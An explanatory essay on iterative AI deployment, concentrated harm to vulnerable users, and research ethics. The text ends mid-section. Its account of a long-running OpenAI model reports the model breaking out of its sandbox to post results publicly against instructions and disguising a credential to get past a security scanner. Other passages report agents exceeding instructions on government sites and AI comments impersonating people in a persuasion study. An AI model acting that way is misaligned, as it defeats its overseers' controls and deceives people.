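# Who bears the costs of learning from AI deployment when average risk is small

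## How AI products are tested on the people who use them

AI companies usually develop a chatbot as a series of versions. They release one to the public, watch how people use it, and apply what they learn to the next. This is commonly called iterative deployment, and its purpose is to make later systems safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made it a principle and gives three reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment*: real use reveals threats and guides safety research, society gets time to adjust, and people get the benefits of the technology. The company took the opposite approach in 2019, when it at first held back a language model, GPT-2, because it worried about malicious uses.

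A new version of an AI product can be harmless to nearly everyone and still seriously harm a few people, such as children, people in a mental health crisis, or people who never used the product. The process of releasing an update shows how this can happen.

### How an update reaches the public

After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, OpenAI described its release process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The process starts offline, without users. Staff run the new model on stored sets of questions and score its answers on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Other tests check whether the model helps a malicious user and how it answers questions about subjects such as suicide or health. Experienced employees also talk to the model to catch problems the scores miss. For its most capable models and risky new features,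 OpenAI adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.

The main advantage of offline testing is that bad answers reach no users. The drawback is that someone has to think of a fault before they can test for it. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, a philosophical study of AI research under real-world conditions, adds that test conditions may not resemble real use, and that a test labelled "safety" or "fairness" may not measure safety or fairness. Hard tests also reveal little about how often faults occur in ordinary use. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it cautions in *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

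OpenAI has therefore begun to replay old conversations before releasing a model to estimate how often faults will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent chats, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another AI model grades the replies, and the researchers count each type of fault. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though one fault occurred 21 times as often as predicted.

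Replaying conversations hurts no one, but it can miss rare harms. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the method cannot reliably measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a million replays, yet a billion real conversations would contain about a hundred such failures. The sample also excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, where people might well discuss subjects too private to store. Each replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a frightened or deluded person would have answered.

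The public first uses the new model in an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, all in aggregate. Such a test is good at showing which version people like but much worse at showing what happened to any one user. Users do not have to volunteer to be included, and when OpenAI proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase in 2025, it described the phase as an addition to the existing process. OpenAI has also announced the purchase of Statsig, whose platform runs A/B tests and feature flags, which turn a version on for some users and not for others.

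Offline and online tests can give different results. Before the August 2026 update, the new GPT-5.6 Sol model did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI's online experiment showed no increase in bad replies on the subject. OpenAI released the update without knowing why the results differed, and promised to investigate and keep monitoring. The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones, or the online experiment may have included too few people at risk to detect a change.

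If the A/B test goes well, the company widens access. In a staged rollout, it does this in steps, each depending on the results of the last. OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it started GPT-3 as a private beta and ended the waiting list only after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. ABC News covered the restriction in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI launched the model more broadly in July, with its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The choice of early users limits what a company can learn. Trusted partners may well find security holes, but they can teach the company very little about how a lonely fourteen-year-old will use the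 product.

A company can also pull a model before launch. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had done this with a model expected to be GPT-6.1.

Once a version is out, staff monitor feedback and usage, and if something is badly wrong they roll it back to the previous version. A full rollback of ChatGPT's main model took OpenAI around 24 hours in 2025. Monitoring can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malware, and then found people using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. But by this stage, any fault that the earlier steps missed is already in the version released to the whole public.

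### Average risk and what it can conceal

Average risk is the expected harm divided by everyone exposed, whoever it falls on. To calculate it, divide the population into groups, multiply each group's share of the population by the risk within that group, and add up the results:

average risk = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Here s is a group's share of the population and r is the chance that one of its members suffers the harm. (If some harms are worse than others, r becomes the expected amount of harm per member.)

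Suppose a product has a billion users and harms 1 in 100,000 of them per year. That rate is small for most purposes, but it means that 10,000 people are harmed each year. If all of them belong to a group that makes up 1% of users, or 10 million people, the risk within that group is 1 in 1,000 and the risk to everyone else is zero. The average risk is still 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. This is an example of concentrated harm, which falls mostly on a small, partly identifiable share of the people exposed.

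Real cases will rarely be this simple. If only half of the harm falls on the 1%, its members face a risk of 1 in 2,000 and everyone else faces about 1 in 198,000. Suppose an update halves the risk for everyone else and raises it by 40% for the 1%. The number of people harmed falls from 5,000 to 2,500 outside the group and rises from 5,000 to 7,000 inside it. The total falls from 10,000 to 9,500, so average risk drops by 5% even though the people who were already in most danger are now considerably worse off.

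By the same arithmetic, a small A/B test can miss a grave problem. If all the harm falls on 1% of users, a test that gives a new version to 100,000 randomly chosen users will include about 1,000 who are at risk. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the company should expect one of them to be harmed over a year, or two if the new version doubles the risk. That difference is too small to detect reliably, and a real test may last only a few weeks. Thumbs-up ratings from the other 99,000 users won't help detect it, because those users aren't at risk.

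### What learning costs, and who pays

When a company releases an AI product and learns from its use, people can be harmed before anyone finds a fault and while the company is fixing it, and the fix can itself be a burden. Harm before discovery is the clearest example of what is sometimes called exploration cost, which is the loss people bear when they receive an uncertain or worse option so that others can learn from the result.

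Staged rollouts reduce some of these costs more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff need twenty reports to recognize a pattern and that one in ten people harmed makes a report. About 200 people will then be harmed before staff discover the problem, whether the company releases to everyone in a day or widens access over six months. A slower release mostly protects the people who would have been harmed after those 200, while reports were still arriving or engineers were still working on a repair, because fewer people use the faulty version during that time.

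Restrictions meant to prevent harm also burden users, but this burden is easier to overlook because it seldom looks like an injury. OpenAI once capped the length of the text its models would write, in order to hinder disinformation, and then learned from a pilot study that such caps had little effect on violations of its rules. People who wanted longer text for innocent purposes had been restricted with little benefit. The company now places tighter limits on users it believes may be under 18, so adults it mistakes for teenagers face limits meant to protect teenagers.

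These costs fall on ordinary users, vulnerable people and bystanders. Ordinary users mostly face small harms, such as a worse answer, a needless refusal or the loss of a feature. Vulnerable people are more likely to suffer harm, or less able to protect their own interests, in a given setting. The same adult may be an ordinary user when asking for a recipe and a vulnerable one during a manic episode. Bystanders are people who are affected by a system but do not use it and never agreed to its terms, such as someone who loses money to a fraudulent email that a chatbot wrote. They do not rate the chatbot's answers, and a calculation of risk per user can leave them out, even though they can be harmed when the product does what its user wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that a user's interests and society's can diverge, and gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which may help the people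 who publish it but make the general supply of information worse.

Mollen points out that researchers in real-world settings often do not know who their subjects are, so they cannot exclude vulnerable people or give them extra protection. They also cannot compensate the people a test harmed if they cannot identify them. Mollen adds that much of the knowledge such tests produce stays inside private companies.

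When a company learns from failures in a deployed product, the improvement often helps people other than those who were harmed. OpenAI reported in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that an update in early October 2025 had cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. People had been using GPT-5 since August. With the same update, OpenAI created new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. Separate published tests for users under 18 followed in August 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report on an October update, again has sections on teenagers and mental health. Mollen doubts that companies can readily turn bad outcomes into repairs, since a language model cannot be redesigned in the targeted way that a toaster or a car can. The October 2025 update suggests that they can repair at least some faults. But the update could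 help only people who used ChatGPT after it arrived, which might include someone who had a bad conversation in September and kept using the product, but not someone who suffered lasting harm and never came back.

The question is whether a company may expose people to a small average risk in order to make later systems safer, when the harm is likely to fall mostly on a few people who may gain nothing from the lesson. If this is sometimes or always wrong, a further question is whether the company should accept a distributional constraint, a limit on how much risk any one group may bear, whatever the total benefit. There are four positions. The first is that companies should learn from release while the stakes are still low. The second is that release should be treated as research on people, with protections such as informed consent, meaning voluntary agreement by someone who understands the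 risks and can refuse without penalty. The third is that small benefits to many people cannot outweigh grave harm to a few. The fourth is that companies should not restrict everyone's access in order to protect a minority.

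## The case for learning from release while stakes are low

The position most favorable to AI companies is that they should release systems early, while the harm from mistakes is still fairly small, and learn from what happens. OpenAI has argued for this since at least 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the TED conference in April 2025 that companies learn to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI safety* (2025).

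The argument has five premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss problems that real use reveals.
2. AI systems improve gradually, so lessons from one system mostly apply to the next.
3. Mistakes do less damage now than they will when systems are more powerful.
4. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and people adapt by using it.
5. Delay withholds benefits from people who could have them now.

If all five are true, a company should practice iterative deployment, provided that the risks of each release are acceptable.

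The premises about testing, gradual progress and the limited harm of early mistakes depend on one another. If laboratory tests found every fault, a company would not need to learn from public use. If lessons did not carry over to later systems, it would expose people to harm and learn little of lasting use. If mistakes were not going to become more harmful, there would be no hurry. The premises about adaptation and delay are more independent, and would support release even if the company learned nothing from it.

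### The reasons behind the premises

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very difficult to plan "in a vacuum". This claim is probably the best supported part of the argument. For example, OpenAI had not foreseen that people would use GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products.

OpenAI explained in 2025 that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can, to arrive in a sudden leap. In such a "discontinuous world", a company can learn little from current systems and can only practice for the leap by treating them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment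 aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted to deploy weaker versions of the technology first, to avoid situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right". If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the company can correct it within days, but it may get no second chance if a system helps someone build a biological weapon.

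But stakes that are low in total can still be high for an individual. Someone who dies because of a chatbot's advice in 2025 has lost as much as someone who dies because of a far more powerful system in 2035. Altman has acknowledged that some users are in more danger than others. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as writing in August 2025 that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, but "a small percentage cannot". Landymore's *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis* reports a later reply to Elon Musk, in which Altman said that of almost a billion users, "some of them may be in very fragile mental states", and that OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while still letting everyone benefit from its tools.

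One premise of this case is that gradual release gives society time to adapt. If a company kept its models secret for five years and then released only the last one, lawmakers would have had no practice in regulating such systems, and workers and schools would have had no time to adjust. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and downsides for themselves and work out what they want.

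But releasing a product can also speed up the whole field. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the main effect of releasing ChatGPT was to set off a surge of interest in and spending on language models. If that is right, the release gave society an earlier warning but less time to act on it. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that might one day lead it to change its plans.

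The final argument for release is its benefits. OpenAI argued in 2023 that broader access to AI would lead to more and better research, spread power more widely, and bring in ideas from more people. By November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, could point to faster scientific discovery, new businesses, help in finding treatments for diseases, and better defense against cyberattacks. A person who would have found a treatment with a chatbot's help, but didn't because the company was still testing it, has also suffered a loss, even though it won't appear in any incident report.

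### The argument as a calculation

The argument compares releasing a system now with holding it back:

value of releasing now = B + F − H

B is the benefit people get now and would miss if the company waited. F is the future harm that the release helps avoid, and H is the harm that the release causes now.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that releasing a system now will harm 100 people. The release has a 50% chance of revealing a fault that laboratory tests would have missed. The repair has an 80% chance of still working on a later, more powerful system, where the same fault would otherwise harm 1,000 people. On average, the release would then prevent harm to 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400 people, four times as many as it harms, before counting its benefits.

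Most of the premises correspond to a number here. The 50% is high because laboratory tests miss things, the 80% is high because progress is gradual, and 1,000 is larger than 100 because later mistakes do more harm. Adaptation adds to F, since people who have already seen AI-written fraud may be harder to fool. B represents the benefits that delay would withhold.

The calculation doesn't depend on who suffers the harm, because H, like average risk, adds up the harm to everyone exposed. The answer would still be to release whether the 100 people were a random sample of users, all fourteen-year-olds, or all people who had never opened the product. The calculation also doesn't require the people who bear H to receive any of B or F.

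Defenders can reasonably reply that if a fault mainly endangers people in a mental health crisis, the same fault in a more powerful system would probably endanger them too. In the example, the release would then harm 100 people in crisis and spare 400 others like them. Someone who expected to have such a crisis, but didn't know when, would have good reason to want the release. But this argument works only when the harm and the lesson concern the same kind of people. It doesn't support a release that harms lonely teenagers and teaches the company how to stop hackers, because that lesson protects other people.

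A company could also change the calculation by giving extra weight to some people, for instance by counting harm to a child twice. OpenAI's stated rule is to mitigate each risk according to its impact and how much the company can affect it today, and neither of these depends on who bears the risk. (Some philosophers would say that extra weights miss the point, because nobody should be adding up harms to different people in the first place.)

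### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, contains the best recent example of this method. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods, and in May it announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff, the model behaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed.

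The new model often kept trying when it ran into the limits of its sandbox, a computing environment isolated from outside systems, whereas earlier models had given up. In one evaluation, it found a significant improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It took about an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its work publicly.

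In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner would not recognize it. It was open with the user about this, writing in its comments that it was trying to get around the scanner.

Many safety controls check one action at a time, and each of the model's steps could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the incidents into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. They also found that models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, so they trained the model to remember them. They built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it and alert the user, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

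OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gave no figures and noted that a model might not misbehave the same way twice. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

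Most of the risk in this case fell on OpenAI's own staff and computers, which is much fairer than usual because OpenAI was also the one that wanted the lesson. But some of the risk fell on other contestants, who had already seen the public submission before OpenAI closed it soon afterward. Six later record-setting entries cited it. These contestants happened to gain from the mistake because the technique was a good one, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part.

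Other outsiders had more to worry about. In September, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. One group found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and reposted it elsewhere online. Others found keys for accessing data at the Department of Education. The agents appear to have disclosed only information that was already public, but OpenAI thought the incidents serious enough to warn the agencies.

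Mowshowitz distinguishes between open and closed iterative deployment, and thinks a company can responsibly be much more aggressive when deployment is closed, because it has better options if something goes wrong. The July episode was mostly closed. It is strong evidence that laboratory tests miss things, but only weak evidence that a company has to release a model to the public to discover what they missed. For some faults, a public release probably is necessary. OpenAI's researchers can test how a model behaves in a sandbox, but they are unlikely to learn how it affects someone who is becoming delusional and talks to it every night. So the faults that most endanger vulnerable people may also be the ones that a company is least able to discover without exposing users to them.

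### Two objections

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's 2025 account of the cautious release of GPT-2 as a product of its old view that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage was closely involved in the discussions about that release and says it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, and Brundage says none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap.

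Brundage thinks the revised history, which treats the GPT-2 episode as an overreaction, is meant to set up a burden of proof. People would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before OpenAI would hold anything back.

A defender of iterative deployment can accept Brundage's history, because the five premises support learning from real use, and a slow release to a few people is real use. The defender can add that the feared misuse of GPT-2 turned out to be minor, so the caution delayed some benefits with little gain. Mowshowitz replies that nobody knew this in 2019, and that the point of a gradual release was to find out while OpenAI could still turn the model off. Brundage seems to have the stronger argument. The value of learning from release is a reason to release eventually, but it doesn't settle how many people a company should expose first or how much evidence of danger should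 stop the release.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a great deal from their predecessors, and Trager was not convinced that the impact would change so little between systems.

If this objection is right, the chance that a repair still works on a later system is lower than the 80% assumed in the calculation above. At 20%, F falls to 100 people and the release prevents only as much harm as it causes. Below 20%, only its immediate benefits could justify the release.

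One reply to Trager's objection is that companies can take smaller steps by releasing more often, and can expose fewer people when a step is large. OpenAI's long-running model supports the objection, because the model's persistence was new and tests designed for earlier models had missed it. But it also shows that a company can take a big step in capability without much damage if it starts with a small group and is willing to pause. The objection does rule out taking big steps in capability and exposure at the same time.

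### How far the labs had qualified the argument by late 2026

OpenAI has presented the argument as conditional. In 2023 it said that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted. In 2025 it said that the risks of some future models might be unacceptable even given their benefits. In that case, it said, it might test the models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools that the models had developed.

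By the autumn of 2026, the companies were holding things back. In September, OpenAI paused model development for the second time in three months. The first pause, in July, followed the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. Condon reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced several delays on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had found that these filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also quotes Amodei as saying the company had limited internal use of one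 frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants all companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

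In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But he describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", whereas Altman described the stakes as relatively low in April 2025.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the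 proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

These changes are consistent with the original argument, which favored early release only because mistakes did little harm. As models become more powerful, a release can do more harm now and might prevent more harm later, and at some point a company can no longer learn from public use without risking serious harm.

But the companies have mostly made exceptions to the argument for cases where the total harm might be enormous. Anthropic's misuse classifiers may well protect bystanders, since a cyberattack can harm people who have never used the model involved. They would do much less for a user whose delusions a chatbot encourages, because that user is not trying to misuse anything. OpenAI's limits on superintelligence would not have helped the "small percentage" of users that Altman worried about in August 2025 either, because ChatGPT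 was nowhere near superintelligent.

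## The case for treating release as research on people

OpenAI argues for early release by comparing total harm with total benefit. A university researcher who wants to experiment on people also has to say whether the subjects agreed, whether a safer method could give the same answer, and why these people were chosen and not others. Some ethicists think a company that releases a system partly to learn from its users should have to answer the same questions.

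The argument starts from how research differs from ordinary treatment. A doctor who prescribes a standard drug is trying to help the patient, so they mostly want the same thing. A doctor who runs a trial also wants to learn something, and may accept risks on the patient's behalf that the patient would refuse. Iterative deployment has the same double purpose, since people use ChatGPT for help, while OpenAI also wants to learn from them.

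### The Belmont Report

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979, is the best-known statement of what researchers owe their subjects. Congress created the commission after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed the progression of syphilis in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available. The US Department of Health and Human Services provides the full text in *Read the Belmont Report*.

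The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide, such as children. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits, and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits.

Much of OpenAI's argument is compatible with the principle of beneficence. The commission accepted that benefits to society can sometimes justify a risk to subjects, as long as researchers protect the subjects' rights. But it gave special weight to effects on the subjects, and it wanted reviewers to check whether a study needs human subjects. OpenAI partly meets that demand by replaying old conversations before a release.

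The principle of justice is harder to reconcile with a calculation of total harm. The commission observed that in the 19th and early 20th centuries, poor patients in hospital wards served as research subjects while the improved care went mainly to private patients. It therefore asked whether researchers had chosen a group because its members were easy to reach, in a weak position or easy to manipulate, rather than for reasons related to the problem being studied. It also asked whether people like them would benefit from the results. The commission thought researchers should ask less burdened people first to take part in risky research that offers no treatment, unless the research concerns the burdened group's own condition.

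A company can reply that it singles no one out, because it assigns users to an A/B test at random. Random assignment does spread exposure evenly, yet nearly all the harm can still fall on people in crisis. The commission was mostly thinking about who enters a study, but with a chatbot it matters more who gets hurt once everyone is in it. Asking who gains is more useful here, because the answer counts against any release whose lessons will mostly protect people other than those it endangers.

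### Why the rules rarely reach AI companies

The US regulations in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) turn these principles into procedures. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". An institutional review board (IRB), a committee with at least one member from outside the institution, must approve a study unless it is exempt.

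How a study is regulated depends heavily on whether it poses more than minimal risk. The general definition of minimal risk compares the expected harm or discomfort with what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations, but it doesn't specify whose daily life. The definition for prisoners uses healthy people as the comparison. Someone who is close to suicide already lives with a high risk of death, so a chatbot could add a lot of danger and still count as minimal risk if the baseline is that person's own life, but not if it is a healthy person's.

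The rules for children become stricter as the risk rises and the benefit to the child falls:

- If the risk is minimal, the IRB needs adequate arrangements for the children's assent and their parents' permission, which the riskier kinds of study need as well.
- If the risk is greater but the study may directly benefit the children taking part, that benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good for them as the available alternatives.
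- If the children won't benefit directly, the risk may be only slightly more than minimal, and the study must be likely to produce vitally important knowledge about their own disorder or condition.
- Any other study needs a decision by the head of HHS, who must consult experts and let the public comment.

A chatbot company could probably argue that its product benefits children directly, for instance by helping with homework. It would then have to compare the new version with the alternatives, including its previous version. It would have much more trouble justifying a test of whether a warmer personality makes fourteen-year-olds come back more often.

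Research on prisoners must fall into a few permitted categories, such as studies of incarceration or of practices likely to improve the prisoners' health or well-being. The risks must also be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept. These rules prevent researchers from treating a prisoner's lack of options as willingness. A user who has nobody else to talk to may also put up with things that a person with more choices would refuse.

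These rules apply only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so they usually don't cover a company that experiments on its own users with its own money. The Food and Drug Administration has a separate definition, which Marshall University summarizes as covering any experiment with a "test article" and one or more human subjects. A drug company therefore needs review even when it pays for a trial itself. But a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally a test article, even if thousands of people use it as a therapist.

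A company could also deny that it is looking for generalizable knowledge. According to guidance from Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College, the revised federal rules don't define this term, and each institution should define it for itself. A test used only to choose between two versions of a product might not qualify. But this defense is hard to reconcile with the argument for iterative deployment, which depends on lessons from one system carrying over to the next. When more of those lessons carry over, the case for early release is stronger, but the release also looks more like research.

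The Belmont commission anticipated part of the problem. In a footnote, it declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because it thought such work might differ substantially from biomedical and behavioral research, and it left the matter to a successor.

International guidelines leave a similar gap. The World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki in October 2024. It now calls on everyone involved in medical research, not only physicians, to uphold its principles, according to Jack Resneck, a physician quoted in the association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024). That would presumably include a software engineer who tests a chatbot as a treatment for depression. But the association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) still covers only medical research, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who tests a general chatbot,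 even though depressed people will use both chatbots.

*International ethical guidelines for health-related research involving humans*, published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) in 2016, includes a guideline on distributing benefits and burdens fairly among participants. Under Guideline 15, researchers and ethics committees should put specific protections in place for vulnerable people, but should not treat every member of a class as vulnerable.

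### Who counts as vulnerable

Research rules usually protect vulnerable people by listing the groups that count as vulnerable. The US rules name children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. A list is easy to check because some groups, such as children, can be identified by age alone, without assessing each person.

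But lists of vulnerable groups differ widely between countries. Findley, Ghosn and Lowe (2024), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, examined all 355 official documents on social and behavioral research from the 107 countries that had them. They began with 153 terms for vulnerable people, of which India's documents used 131, China's two and Russia's none. Displaced and trafficked people hardly appeared anywhere, though it is hard to think of a sensible definition of vulnerability that would exclude them. Only three of the 11 most prominent ethics standards define vulnerability.

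Lists of vulnerable groups also include people who don't need protection from a particular study. A pregnant woman may need protection in a drug trial but not in a survey about voting. Findley and colleagues therefore distinguish inherent vulnerability, such as cognitive impairment, from vulnerability that comes from a person's situation, such as living under political repression. They add a third kind, which the research itself creates or makes worse, and think researchers should give this kind the most attention.

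The bioethicist Florencia Luna argued in *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009) that vulnerability comes in layers and is not a label that a person either has or lacks. A woman may have one layer because she is poor, another because she cannot read, and another because her country doesn't respect her reproductive rights. Researchers may be able to remove one layer, for example by explaining the study aloud, while the others remain. In later work Luna suggested dealing first with the layers that are likely to set off others.

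Viewing vulnerability as layers fits chatbot users better than a list of protected groups does. An adult who is recently divorced, sleeping badly and talking to a chatbot for six hours a night doesn't belong to any protected group, but each of these circumstances can add a layer of vulnerability. If the chatbot then encourages a delusion, it adds another. The company could remove some of these layers without banning the user, perhaps by making the chatbot less flattering or by having it suggest a break.

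The new Declaration of Helsinki similarly recognizes that people may be in situations of vulnerability because of factors that are either fixed or "contextual and dynamic", according to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024).

The drawback of layers is that somebody has to look for them. A researcher with 50 subjects can talk to each one, but a company with a billion users has to infer the layers from their messages, and will make mistakes and learn intimate things about people in the process. It also can't treat everyone as equally vulnerable, since nearly any large group contains people with several layers. Findley and colleagues cite a US estimate that 22.8% of adults had a mental illness in 2021. It seems best to keep fixed rules for groups that are fairly easy to define, such as minors, and to use layers to decide what else to watch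 for during a test.

### Three experiments on people who had not agreed

In January 2012, Facebook changed what hundreds of thousands of people saw in their news feeds for a week, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The company then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. The study covered 689,003 users, including control groups. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about 0.1 percentage points lower, and the researchers concluded that emotions can spread through a social network.

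The study, published in 2014, argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Many critics thought this was absurd, because hardly anyone who joins a social network thinks they are volunteering for a psychology experiment. Facebook's partners at Cornell University had asked their institutional review board about the study, but the board decided no review was necessary because Facebook had already collected the data.

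An average effect of 0.1 percentage points is tiny, and most people in the study were probably unharmed. But the average doesn't measure the effect on users who were already depressed. If major depression was as common among users as among US adults in 2021 (8.3%), the study included about 57,000 people with it. Nobody knows whether a week of gloomier posts hurt any of them, because the study wasn't designed to measure that.

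Koko, a nonprofit that runs an online peer support service, worked with people who were more obviously vulnerable. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used the language model GPT-3 to help provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. The model drafted about 30,000 messages, which volunteers could edit or send as they were. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times fell by half. But Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, and Koko soon withdrew the feature.

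Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that users had known about the feature and that he had phrased the announcement badly. If so, Koko's conduct was more defensible than Facebook's. Koko was also testing something that might have helped the participants, which the Belmont commission would have counted in its favor. But every recipient had come to Koko for emotional support, and no independent committee had considered what might happen if the experiment went wrong.

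A committee did review the third experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counselor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers had another model guess the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so that the AI could tailor its argument to them. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as a human baseline.

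The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after it ended, and the moderators told the forum's users in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments, but the advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university warned the lead researcher but described the risks, including trauma, as minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

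"Minimal" is less convincing for a rape survivor who confided in a supposed fellow survivor and then discovered that person had never existed, though it may be right for the average reader. The researchers also had a safer option. OpenAI had already measured persuasion by taking posts from the same forum, having its models write replies, and showing the replies to paid testers without posting them. This method wouldn't have shown exactly how real forum members respond, but the researchers would have needed a very good reason to deceive people instead.

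The Zurich case suggests that ethics review is not enough. Facebook could run its experiment because no committee had authority over it, but the Zurich researchers had a committee and didn't follow its advice.

### Applying the duties to companies

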